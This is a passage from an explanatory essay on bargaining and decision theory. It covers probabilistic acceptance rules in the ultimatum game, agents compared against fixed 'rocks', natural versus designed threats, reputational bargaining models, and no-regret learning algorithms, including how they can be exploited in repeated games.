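The rule is much more forgiving than the students were. If the players honestly disagree over whether $4 or $5 is fair, only about one deal in six fails. A reader of Samin's post had thought of a simpler rule, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder then refuses half of all fair offers.

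Arbital suggests that the students may be harsher than the rule requires because other responders are more lenient. Suppose a responder accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. Some other responders are "doves" who accept them 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than 1 in 14 responders are doves, it does better by offering everyone $3 than a fair $5. A responder who wants fair offers then has to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

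Any refusal wastes money, since both players would have preferred the deal. Stuart Armstrong had proved that, in a related bargaining problem, no method can avoid all waste and also give the players no reason to lie about what they want. In response, Yudkowsky accepted some waste. His rule wastes as little as he could manage while ensuring that players gain nothing by claiming that an unfair share is fair.

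The formula doesn't establish that $5 is fair. A responder who considers $9 its fair share could accept lower offers with a probability slightly under $1/(10-x)$. It would then accept an even split less than a fifth of the time, and its proposer would do best by offering $9. Yudkowsky expects the proposer to resist this by using the same rule. If the responder is a robot whose designer made it refuse anything under $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the robot averages slightly less than $5. The proposer then averages only about 55 cents, but nobody gains by building such robots. Honest disagreement about fairness is a harder problem, which comes up again with commitment races.

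The rule also works only if the responder follows it when the random choice comes out as "refuse". *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial-technology company who tried this by telling their boss, before the yearly review, that they had a 100% chance of staying if they got the top rating, 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, so had to trust that a different number would have made the employee resign.

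A commenter there made two further objections. The first is that random refusal can't get a better offer from a rational proposer than flatly refusing everything under $5 would, and it may tempt an optimist to make a low offer. This is correct, but the rule's advantage is how much it saves when someone makes a low offer anyway. The second is that the proposer may have fixed its offer before it heard about the rule. Samin answers that the responder should accept a $4 offer with the same probability however the proposer arrived at it. If a prior commitment made the responder more willing to accept, proposers would have a reason to commit.

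### When the proposer can ask again

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the game. In ordinary haggling the proposer can come back with another offer. If the responder treats each offer separately, a patient proposer can start at $1 and add a dollar after each refusal until it reaches $5. At the limit $p(x) = 5/(10-x)$, each offer is worth $5 to the proposer if the game gets that far, so altogether it averages

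$$5\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{21} + \tfrac{1}{126}\right) \approx 8.33.$$

The fractions are the chances that the responder has refused every offer so far. The responder ends up with $1.67 on average, even though it followed its rule for every offer. The proposer could do even better by repeating the $1 offer until the responder randomly accepted.

One could try to stop this by deciding that after one refusal, only a fair offer will do. A commenter on Samin's post showed that the proposer still gains. It opens with a 9:1 split in its own favour, which the responder accepts about half of the time, and offers 5:5 if the responder refuses. The proposer averages

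$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5) = 7,$$

which leaves the responder with 3. (With the exact limit of 5/9 in place of a half, it is 7.22 and 2.78.) The first offer has become a free gamble, because the proposer can always fall back on the fair split.

Samin answered that the responder should always refuse the first offer from a proposer who improves their offers after a refusal. It should then explain its rule and make clear that if it refuses the next offer, there won't be another. Alternatively, it can keep refusing and making counteroffers that favour itself until the proposer will go no further. Either way, the responder randomizes only once, when deciding whether to accept the final offer.

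This works if the responder can recognise a final offer and refusing it ends the negotiation. The commenter wasn't convinced. Someone might walk away honestly, then come back with a better offer after finding that their alternative is worse than they thought or learning something new about what the goods are worth. A responder who never reopens a negotiation loses these deals, but one who does can't always tell an honest change of mind from a tactic. The commenter didn't see a strategy that would allow for honest changes of mind without inviting the tactic.

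### An agent against itself and against a rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* removes the difference between proposer and responder. In its ten-dollar game, both players simultaneously claim a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1.

The post uses the game to prove that for every agent X, there is some problem in which a rock does better. The proof depends on how X plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it.

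X always claims $1 against the $9 rock, so a $9 rock playing against X gets $9. If a second copy of X plays against X instead, the two copies are in the same position and so have the same average payoff. They can't get more than $10 between them, so each averages at most $5, which is at least $4 less than the rock gets.

**X sometimes claims more than $1 against the $9 rock.** If the counterpart is that rock, the claims exceed $10 whenever X claims more than $1, and X gets nothing. X therefore averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time.

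Every agent fits one of these descriptions, so each agent does worse than a rock in some situation. The proof doesn't require X to read its opponents, because even an agent that can't tell a rock from a copy of itself has some way of playing against the rock.

The payoffs also set a minimum size for the loss. Let $y$ be the probability that X yields to the $9 rock by claiming $1. The rock averages $9y$ dollars against X, while X averages at most five dollars against its own copy, so X falls behind by at least $9y - 5$ dollars. Against the $9 rock, X averages $y$ dollars, which is $1 - y$ less than a $1 rock would get. Raising $y$ widens the first gap and narrows the second. They are equal at $y = 0.6$, where both are 40 cents, so every agent must fall at least 40 cents behind a rock in one of the two problems.

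| X yields to the $9 rock | $9 rock against X | X against X | X against the $9 rock | $1 rock against the $9 rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $9.00 | At most $5 | $1.00 | $1 |
| 60% of the time | $5.40 | At most $5 | $0.60 | $1 |
| 55% of the time (Yudkowsky's rule) | $4.97 | $5 | $0.55 | $1 |
| Never | $0 | At most $5 | $0 | $1 |

Yudkowsky's rule does well in the first problem. Two agents that follow it claim $5 each, while a $9 rock averages $4.97 against one of them. One reader of the post thought the rule therefore answered the post's argument. The reply was that the post had assumed LDT would always yield to the rock, and that if it doesn't, the other half of the proof applies. The third row of the table supports this reply, since the rule earns 55 cents against the $9 rock and claiming $1 every time would have earned a dollar.

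### Turning into the rock

An agent that always yields to $9 rocks seems to have an easy solution to the first problem. If a $9 rock gets $9 from X, the agent playing against X can copy the rock. The post describes a common intuition that an LDT agent can never regret being LDT, because it could always pretend to be whatever agent the environment favours.

But if X yields to anything that claims $9, everyone who understands this will turn into a $9 rock before meeting X, or send a robot that always claims $9, and X will get $1 every time. X does better if, like the player in the first section, it yields only to rocks that nobody made to exploit it. Two copies of X also can't both profit from turning into $9 rocks, since they would claim $18 between them and get nothing.

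An agent that stays as it is can get about $5 from a choosy X, while one that turns itself into a $9 rock gets nothing. One of the post's critics concluded that someone building an AI has no real choice here. A builder who noticed the rock's success and made a $9 rock would get slightly less than $5 from an agent using Yudkowsky's rule, so LDT does no worse than any other option the builder had.

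This defends the builder well, but it gives up part of the original claim, because an agent that meets a choosy X can do worse than a rock without making a mistake.

An agent that refuses the $9 rock has no such defence. It could have copied the better-performing $1 rock by claiming $1 at that moment. This would have worked because the $9 rock's demand is the same regardless of who claims the remaining dollar or why.

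### Is the proof fair?

The objection from the first section, that this isn't a fair problem, holds only if X considers its opponent's history when deciding whether to yield. If X instead yields to anything that will claim $9, a natural rock and a converted one get the same payoff from X. The problem is then fair, and a $9 rock still gets $9 where X would have got at most $5. The objection also fails when X's opponent is the painted rock, because only the number X names affects the outcome.

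The post's author argued instead that if a game against an LDT agent doesn't count as a fair problem, then perhaps LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. Otherwise LDT could be declared the winner of a contest that excludes it. One can fix this by choosing any class of acceptable problems and then accepting only agents that can be used as opponents without taking a problem out of that class. The two-case proof then works for every acceptable agent, provided that the game against the $9 rock is also acceptable.

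Both of the proof's comparisons are between players in the same seat, so the complaint that the post compares a player with its opponent also fails. When the opponent is X, the proof compares X with a $9 rock. When the opponent is the $9 rock, it compares X with a $1 rock. No single rock has to do well in both comparisons.

One reader found it meaningless to call a rock more rational than an agent, because a rock has no preferences and gains nothing from winning. This affects the post's wording more than its result, because Yudkowsky's standard depends only on how much money the player in that position would have received, not on whether the player is rational or enjoys the $9. The same reader added that if someone had put the rock there to exploit the agent, the real opponent is that person. The proof, though, requires only that a $9 rock could appear by accident.

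Several readers found the result unsurprising. For any decision procedure, one can imagine an environment that predicts its choices and arranges the worst possible outcome, much as one can write a program that defects only against one particular opponent. The ten-dollar game is unusual because it needs no such hostile environment, since the agent's two counterparts are a copy of itself and a rock.

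Yudkowsky's exception for those who pay to punish particular decision procedures covers part of the result. When a choosy X meets an agent that has turned itself into a $9 rock, it could claim $1 and get it. Instead it claims more and gets nothing, so it gives up a dollar to deny the opponent $9. This is close to the exception, although the punisher is the kind of agent Yudkowsky recommends. An agent that could always tell natural rocks from designed ones might therefore meet his standard in both problems. It would take $1 from a natural $9 rock, as a $1 rock would. Against its own copy, it could earn less than a natural $9 rock would, but it could cite the exception.

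An agent that can't tell them apart and follows the probabilistic rule has no excuse of this kind, since a natural $9 rock isn't punishing anyone. It may still be right to accept the loss. Suppose a share $s$ of its counterparts read its policy and make whichever claim pays them most, while the rest claim $9 regardless. If it always yields, all of them claim $9 and it gets $1 from each. If it uses the rule, those who read its policy claim $5, and it averages

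$$5s + 0.55(1-s).$$

This is more than $1 if $s$ is above about 10%. If a smaller share of its counterparts would change their claims, the agent should take the dollar.

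## Natural obstacles and agents that imitate them

A farmer would be foolish to leave a crop in the ground because the yield was "unfair". The field won't produce more next year for a farmer known to refuse small harvests. Likewise, a driver who never gives in to threats should still swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. Nobody made the field poor or set the boulder rolling to get something out of the farmer or the driver.

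Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected to Mikhail Samin's advice on threats. Samin had written that a target should resist even a stone with "Threat" written on it, although the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the target's. Dai replied that everyone swerves for a boulder, and also for a charging animal that is too stupid to work out what they are thinking. If so, agents gain by passing themselves off as boulders, and may even gain by no longer modelling other people's reasoning at all.

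Samin answered that an LDT agent swerves if doing so has no effect on how many boulders come its way. But if someone rolled the boulder, or turned into one, because some agents would swerve, the LDT agent doesn't swerve. It therefore yields to natural rocks, which are fixed for reasons unrelated to anyone's response, and resists designed rocks, which someone made fixed to get others to yield.

With real boulders, drivers would have to take very large risks to deter anyone this way. Suppose a robber spends $5 on rolling a boulder at a car and takes $100 from a driver who swerves into the ditch. The robbery is unprofitable only if drivers swerve less than 5% of the time. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, a target could yield 96% of the time because the threatener lost 100 points with each refusal. When a driver refuses to swerve, the robber loses only the boulder, so drivers would have to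 accept being crushed 19 times out of 20. For agents that disguise themselves as charging animals, Samin suggested putting some of them to sleep with a gun, which is a much less dangerous way to resist. A driver without such an option should probably swerve and leave deterrence to the police.

### Whoever sent the rock

Another of Samin's readers thought the puzzle goes away once we ask who gains if the target yields. An agent that turns itself into a rock for one encounter and then collects the gains was an ordinary player throughout. If an agent sends a rock in its place, the target is playing against the sender. If nobody gains, the rock is part of the environment. The reader granted that a target may not know which of these it faces, but didn't think this was a problem for LDT in particular, since a smart enough opponent can deceive an agent with any decision theory.

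This is a good account of what makes a rock designed, but it doesn't give the target a reliable test. A garage at the bottom of the hill profits from every car that ends up in the ditch, whether or not the garage's owner pushed the boulder. A designed rock can also outlast its designer. If someone dies after building a machine that claims $9, refusing the machine no longer costs him anything. A policy of refusing it helps only if he would have taken that policy into account when he built the machine.

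A firm can use an employee who has no authority to make concessions in place of a rock. One reader gave the example of customer-service staff who keep their jobs by sending aggrieved customers away empty-handed and never passing a complaint upwards. A clerk with no authority to give refunds can't give one, however stubborn the customer is. Samin replied that a smart agent doesn't need such a clerk, because it can simply decide as a negotiator with limited authority would. That works if customers can read the firm's policy. If they can't, they will find a clerk who is visibly unable to pay more convincing than a manager who says he won't.

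*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) counts tacit manoeuvres as bargaining if each side considers the expectations its actions create. The firm is bargaining in this sense even though its clerk never negotiates. Economists call the use of such a clerk strategic delegation, and it depends on the other side knowing the delegate's instructions. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if the instructions are secret, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes (where each side's choice is a best response to the other's) as it would without a delegate.

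But publicity can also work against the firm. The clearer it is that the firm limited what the clerk can do in order to make customers give up, the more reason a customer who follows Samin's advice has to resist. The firm would prefer this customer to think the limit is there to prevent fraud. The firm may have both reasons, and a customer on the phone can't find out whether it would drop the rule if nobody ever gave up.

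### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose an agent faces a demand for $9 of the $10 and doesn't know where it came from. Let $q$ be the share of such demands that come from natural rocks. The rest come from designers, who would offer $5 to an agent known to resist. Always yielding earns $1. Accepting 5/9 of the time, roughly as Yudkowsky's rule does, earns about $0.56 from a natural rock and $5 from a designer. This is better than always yielding if $q$ is below 0.9. As in the ten-dollar game, more than about a tenth of the counterparts must respond to the agent's policy.

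The table compares this with refusing every $9 demand, and with being able to tell the two kinds of rock apart perfectly.

| Natural share $q$ | Always yield | Accept 5/9 of the time | Always refuse | Yield only to natural rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | $4.56 | $4.50 | $4.60 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.40 |
| 95% | $1.00 | $0.78 | $0.25 | $1.20 |

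An agent that can't tell natural obstacles from agents that imitate them should resist even if most of the demands are natural, because resisting a natural rock costs it only 44 cents, while yielding to a designer costs it $4.

If every designer knows that the agent resists and therefore offers $5, however, the only $9 demands the agent meets come from natural rocks. When it meets one, it can work this out and see that accepting would earn it $1 instead of 56 cents on average. But if it accepted for this reason, designers could predict that and would go back to demanding $9. As in the Bomb case, the policy is best when judged in advance but looks like a mistake once the agent sees its situation.

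The calculation also assumes that designers respond to this agent's policy. Some won't, for example because they built the rock before they knew whom it would meet. Only designers who respond count towards the required tenth, so if half of the demands are natural, more than a fifth of the designers must respond. If none do, the agent gets 56 cents from everyone and would do better to yield, as it would to a field.

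Samin would resist the unresponsive designers as well. It takes many refusals to influence a designer who sends the same rock to a thousand strangers. If a share $w$ of the strangers refuse outright and the rest yield, the designer averages $9(1-w)$ dollars by demanding $9, so he does better by settling for $5 once $w$ is above 4/9. An LDT agent that thinks many of the others reason as it does can count their refusals as part of what it is choosing. If it has no reason to think this, it gives up 44 cents each time for the benefit of strangers.

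Being able to recognise designed rocks helps, but only if the agent is hard on the ones it catches. Suppose it always yields to a rock that looks natural, and a designer's imitation passes as natural with probability $f$. If the agent accepts a detected imitation with probability $a$, the designer averages

$$9f + 9(1-f)a.$$

The imitator's expected payoff from imitation has to be less than the $5 he could get honestly. If one imitation in ten passes as natural, the agent can accept about half of those it detects. If half pass, it can accept only about one in nine. If more than 5/9 pass, imitation is profitable even when the agent refuses every one it detects, so to deter imitation it would also have to refuse some rocks that look natural.

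An imitation may also be expensive to make. A designer who could get $5 without one and $9 with one gains at most $4 from it. If a convincing imitation costs more than that, the agent can safely yield to anything that looks natural.

### Bargainers who might be stubborn

Economists have modelled the same problem for people who can't read each other's policies and must judge by behaviour. In a 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson considered two players who take turns making offers. One of them has a small chance of being a stubborn type who always demands the same share and never accepts less. In *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), a survey of this research, Fanning and Wolitzky explain that if both players are patient, the possibly stubborn player gets nearly all of that share. Someone who has a small chance of being a $9 rock therefore gets about $9, even if they are an ordinary bargainer.

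The other player will hold out only if they expect the demand to soften soon. Each time it doesn't, they become more confident that they are facing a real rock, and eventually they accept. If the players can make offers quickly, this takes almost no time. Dai was right that yielding to rocks makes it profitable to imitate them, and in this model the imitator needs only to keep repeating the demand.

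*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extended the model so that either player may be stubborn. An ordinary player who proposes a compromise shows that they aren't a rock, while the other player still might be. By Myerson's result, the player who proposed the compromise must then accept the other's demand almost immediately. In lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) describes revealing that one is rational as basically "admitting defeat". Both players therefore imitate rocks, and each waits for the other to give in.

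We can calculate how long they wait. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share that player $i$ demands, and $r_i$ the rate at which delay reduces the value of the money to them. By waiting, player $i$ loses interest on the $1-\alpha_j$ they could have now, but gains $\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1$ if player $j$ gives in first. For both to keep waiting without being certain to, each has to give in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. For player $j$, this rate is

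$$\lambda_j = \frac{r_i(1-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}.$$

Suppose both players demand $9 of the $10, each has a 10% chance of being a real rock, and delay costs each of them 1% of the value per day. Each then gives in at a rate of only 0.125% per day, so the chance of an agreement takes about nine months to reach one half. A year of stubbornness raises the chance that the other player is a real rock only from 10% to about 16%. If neither has given in after about five years, both are certainly rocks and they will never agree.

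An ordinary player in this contest expects to get $1, since giving in at once gets them $1 and they are indifferent between that and waiting. So imitating a $9 rock earns them no more than surrendering would, and on average the two players lose more than $8 of the $10 to delay. Both players are rocks in only one contest out of a hundred, so nearly all of this loss comes from contests in which at least one player could have compromised.

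The results are much less wasteful if players can choose which kind of rock to imitate, because a modest demand puts a player in a stronger position. Suppose one of two otherwise identical players demands $9 and the other demands $6. The $6 player leaves $4 for their opponent, who therefore loses more by waiting than they would against a $9 demand. To keep the opponent waiting, the $6 player has to give in four times as fast as the $9 player does. Each day that the $6 player doesn't give in is then stronger evidence that they are a real rock. To make up for this, the $9 player gives in at the very start with a probability of 82% if each player has a 10% chance of being a rock, and the $6 player averages $5.11. If the chance of being a rock is 1%, these figures rise to 97% and $5.84. An ordinary player who demands $9 gets $4 in both cases.

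If real rocks become extremely rare on both sides and there are enough kinds of rock to imitate, the delay disappears. Player $i$ then gets a share of about

$$\frac{r_j}{r_i+r_j}.$$

In Abreu and Gul's model, two equally patient players each get $5. If one is twice as impatient as the other, the more patient one gets $6.67. Yudkowsky's acceptance rule starts from $5 because an even split is fair, but in this model the even split results simply from the players' equal patience.

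The players can also avoid the contest if they have an alternative to bargaining. Suppose each can leave and get $2 elsewhere. A player then gains nothing by convincing the other that they are a $9 rock, because the other will leave rather than accept $1. Compte and Jehiel, whose 2002 paper Fanning and Wolitzky discuss, showed that under such conditions neither player imitates a rock and they agree immediately. This result depends on rocks demanding so much that leaving is better than yielding, which may not be true if some ask for only a little more than half.

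Real people do some of this, but not very accurately. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, described in the survey, some people faced a computer with a fixed demand without knowing whether it was a computer or another person. They made the computer's demand more often than people who knew they were facing a person. But many still asked for an even split, and agreement took longer than the model predicts. In a later experiment, letting people walk away reduced the imitation of greedy computers but didn't reduce waste, because people walked away too often.

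Abreu and Gul assume that some players are stubborn without explaining why. An evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi, also described in the survey, offers one explanation. If ordinary players incur a small penalty for being more sophisticated, stubborn types survive in every stable population, and wherever some of them demand $9, others demand only $1. Nobody designed these types, but they survive because of how others respond to them, so they don't clearly belong to either of Samin's categories. An animal that charges because its ancestors' rivals backed off is similar. Refusing to back off might eventually make such animals rarer, but it won't stop the one that is charging now.

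Other stubborn players choose what to be stubborn about. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2025) gives the example of Theresa May, who announced "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations that she could not have abandoned without political damage at home. In the paper's model, each player privately learns whether they will be able to back down and then picks a demand. Letting stubborn players choose their demands makes them closer to designed rocks, and it removes Abreu and Gul's clear prediction. When stubborn players are rare, there are equilibria with almost any amount of waste, because players can treat any unexpected demand as a bluff, which makes it hard to move away from customary demands. When stubborn players are common, the two sides either agree immediately or wait so long that neither gains much.

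## Repeated play: matching the best fixed choice

The bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model learn about an opponent by waiting. A player who plays the same game thousands of times can instead learn from its payoffs, without any theory about its opponent. In a single game, an agent that couldn't tell a "defect" rock from a matcher couldn't do as well as the best rock against each. Over many rounds, a learner can come very close to the payoff of the best rock that makes the same move every time, provided that the learner's own moves don't influence the other side's.

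### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Suppose a learner chooses among $N$ actions in each of $T$ rounds, and every payoff is between 0 and 1. After the last round, we calculate what each action would have earned if the learner had played it every round *and the other side had made the same moves*. The learner's external regret is the highest of these totals minus what the learner earned. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

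Hedge is a simple no-regret algorithm, which Freund and Schapire (1996) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, find out what each action would have earned. If an action would have earned $x$, multiply its weight by $e^{\eta x}$.
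4. Go back to step 2.

The number $\eta$ controls how fast the learner reacts. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves that Hedge's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \quad\text{which is}\quad \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \quad\text{if}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}.$$

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59 points in total, or 0.006 per round. An action 100 points ahead of the other has about ten times the weight.

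The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at $N$. If the best action would have earned $G^*$ in total, its weight ends at $e^{\eta G^*}$, so the sum ends at least that high. But in a round where Hedge's expected gain is $g$, the logarithm of the sum rises by at most $\eta g + \eta^2/8$. Hedge's total expected gain therefore can't be far below $G^*$. The argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves, even if it knows the algorithm, as long as it can't see the next random draw.

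Hedge needs $T$ in advance to set $\eta$. A version that lowers $\eta$ over time doesn't, but its bound is twice as large, at about 118 points. Hedge also needs the payoffs that the actions it didn't choose would have earned. A related algorithm, EXP3, uses only the payoff it receives, and its bound in the same example is about 312 points.

### Tit-for-tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against it, a "cooperate" rock earns 3 every round, while a "defect" rock earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

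A no-regret learner ends up playing almost like the "defect" rock. Each time it cooperates, it earns at least 1 point less than it would have by defecting against the same move, so its regret in points is at least the number of times it cooperates. The payoffs now run from 0 to 5, which makes Hedge's regret bound five times as large, or about 294 points. Hedge can therefore cooperate in at most about 294 of the 10,000 rounds on average. By a rough calculation, the actual number is about 120, nearly all of them early on.

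| Against tit-for-tat for 10,000 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Shortfall from the "cooperate" rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" rock | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| "Defect" rock | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |
| Hedge | About 10,300 | About 150 | About 19,700 |

Hedge meets its guarantee but earns only about a third as much as the better rock. After each round, it scores cooperation against the move tit-for-tat actually made. That move was usually "defect", because Hedge had defected the round before, so cooperation usually scores 0. The scores don't account for how a run of cooperation would have changed tit-for-tat's moves.

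External regret holds the other player's moves fixed, much as a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem holds the contents of the boxes fixed. But the problem here doesn't come from CDT, because the learner's move today causes tit-for-tat's move tomorrow, and a CDT agent that knew this would cooperate until the last round.

### Counting the opponent's reaction

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts. External regret compares the learner with an impossible player, who takes a different action while the opponent keeps responding to the learner's real moves. A learner can even reduce its regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

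They proposed *policy regret* instead. Write $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the payoff in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The first sum is what a rock would have earned if it had played $a$ from the start and the opponent had reacted to the rock. This is the same-seat comparison, and the last column of the table shows it for tit-for-tat.

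No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that looks only at the learner's first move. If the learner opens with a certain action, it loses a point in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. One of the learner's two actions must have at least an even chance of being played first. If the opponent punishes that action, the learner loses at least half a point per later round on average, while a rock that always plays the other action loses nothing. The learner's external regret is zero throughout, because its later moves don't affect its losses.

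The positive result is for opponents with a limited memory, whose reactions depend only on the learner's last $m$ moves. The learner groups the rounds into batches, plays one action for a whole batch, and then gives an ordinary no-regret algorithm the average payoff it earned, as if the batch were a single round. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, then with batches of $\tau$ rounds the policy regret is at most

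$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau,$$

as long as $\tau$ is greater than $m$. The middle term is there because the opponent may spend the first $m$ rounds of each batch reacting to the previous one. Longer batches waste less time this way but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With EXP3 and the best batch length, policy regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for external regret.

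Because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, batches of three rounds are long enough to show the benefit of cooperating. A cooperative batch earns 3 points per round if the previous batch was cooperative and 2 if it wasn't, while a batch of defection earns 2.33 and 1, respectively. Over 10,000 rounds, with batches of 16, the formula guarantees at least 2.06 points per round. Over a million rounds, with batches of about 74, the guarantee rises to 2.80.

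De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had earlier designed a similar algorithm. It follows one strategy at a time, plays each strategy for one round longer whenever it returns to it, and counts only the payoffs the strategy actually earned. In the long run, the algorithm does as well as the best available strategy would have done alone if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that each strategy's average payoff eventually stops depending on what happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards both rocks. An opponent that defects forever after a single defection isn't flexible, and a learner that experiments with defecting will earn less in every later round than if it had kept cooperating.

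Limited memory is a stronger assumption than it sounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that even if each player remembers only a few rounds, an early move can change how the opponent plays long afterwards, because the players keep reacting to each other. For example, tit-for-tat players remember only one round, but if two of them are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

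A player can't always keep both kinds of regret low. The "cooperate" rock's external regret against tit-for-tat is 2 points per round, even though no rock could have earned more. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents, every strategy has high regret of at least one kind. The conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that change their behaviour gradually, as Hedge does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two Hedge learners soon defect against each other and earn about 1 point per round. A "cooperate" rock in place of either would have earned only about 220 points in 10,000 rounds, because the other learner would still have learned to defect.

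### Committing against a learner

Companies use learning algorithms to set prices and bid for advertising, so it matters how well an opponent can do against one. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a fixed, possibly randomized strategy before the other player chooses its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The player repeats the strategy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner finds the best response by itself.

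In the ten-dollar game, this means a $9 rock gets most of the money. Hedge can claim any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $9. Over 10,000 rounds against the rock, Hedge has a regret of at most about $943, so it must claim $1 in at least 9,057 rounds. The rock therefore averages at least $8.15 per round. Learners of this sort yield to the rock whether it is natural or designed.

Some opponents can do even better than by committing to one strategy. Deng and colleagues consider *mean-based* learners, such as Hedge and EXP3, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is far below that of the best action. The following game, adapted from theirs, shows how to exploit such a learner. The exploiter chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

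| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter's Stackelberg value is 0. The exploiter wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle.

Instead, the exploiter can play Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always plays whichever action has the highest total so far. It plays Left during the first half, after which the totals are 500 for Left, 0 for Right and -5,000 for Middle. When the exploiter switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 500 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best action in every round, but its total stays below Right's until the very end. The exploiter earns 2 points in each of the last 4,500 rounds, an average of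 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner earns 0 points in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. But it would have gained 4,500 points if it had played Middle every time it chose Right. The exploiter's schedule is also a rock, since it doesn't depend on what the learner does.

A stricter measure, *swap regret*, detects this mistake. It compares the learner's total payoff with what the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, such as Right with Middle, and it allows a different replacement for each action. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so nobody can exploit Hedge in the Prisoner's Dilemma in this way.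 But low swap regret doesn't reduce the Stackelberg value of the ten-dollar game, which is still $9.

Recent papers describe further limits to this protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the exploiter's advantage may take a very long time to fade, and that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with a limited budget can't guarantee even low external regret against every sequence of moves, because it doesn't know whether to spend its money now or save it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that working out the *best* way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. However, a crude schedule like the one above is often enough to exploit one.

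### The chain-store paradox

Repeated play also lets others learn about you, so a player may fight at a loss today to influence what they do tomorrow. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (a 1974 working paper, published as an article in 1978), Selten found that this sensible-looking strategy conflicts with standard game theory.

A chain has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter the market, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. A competitor that stays out earns 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both 0.

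The chain wants its competitors to believe that it always fights. If they all believed it, the chain would earn 100 in total. Even if the first 11 entered and it fought them all, it would earn 45 from the other nine, which is more than the 40 it would earn by sharing every market.

But in the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. The chain then has nothing to gain by fighting in the 19th town, since the last competitor will enter anyway. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains, the same argument applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40.

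A chain known to be an "always fight" rock would earn 60 more. Copying the rock doesn't help, because competitors are certain that the chain is rational and expect it to share the next market however often it has fought. Selten called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and theory, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

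In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt removes the paradox. Suppose the competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain is a rock that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate the rock, because sharing the market even once would show that it is not one.

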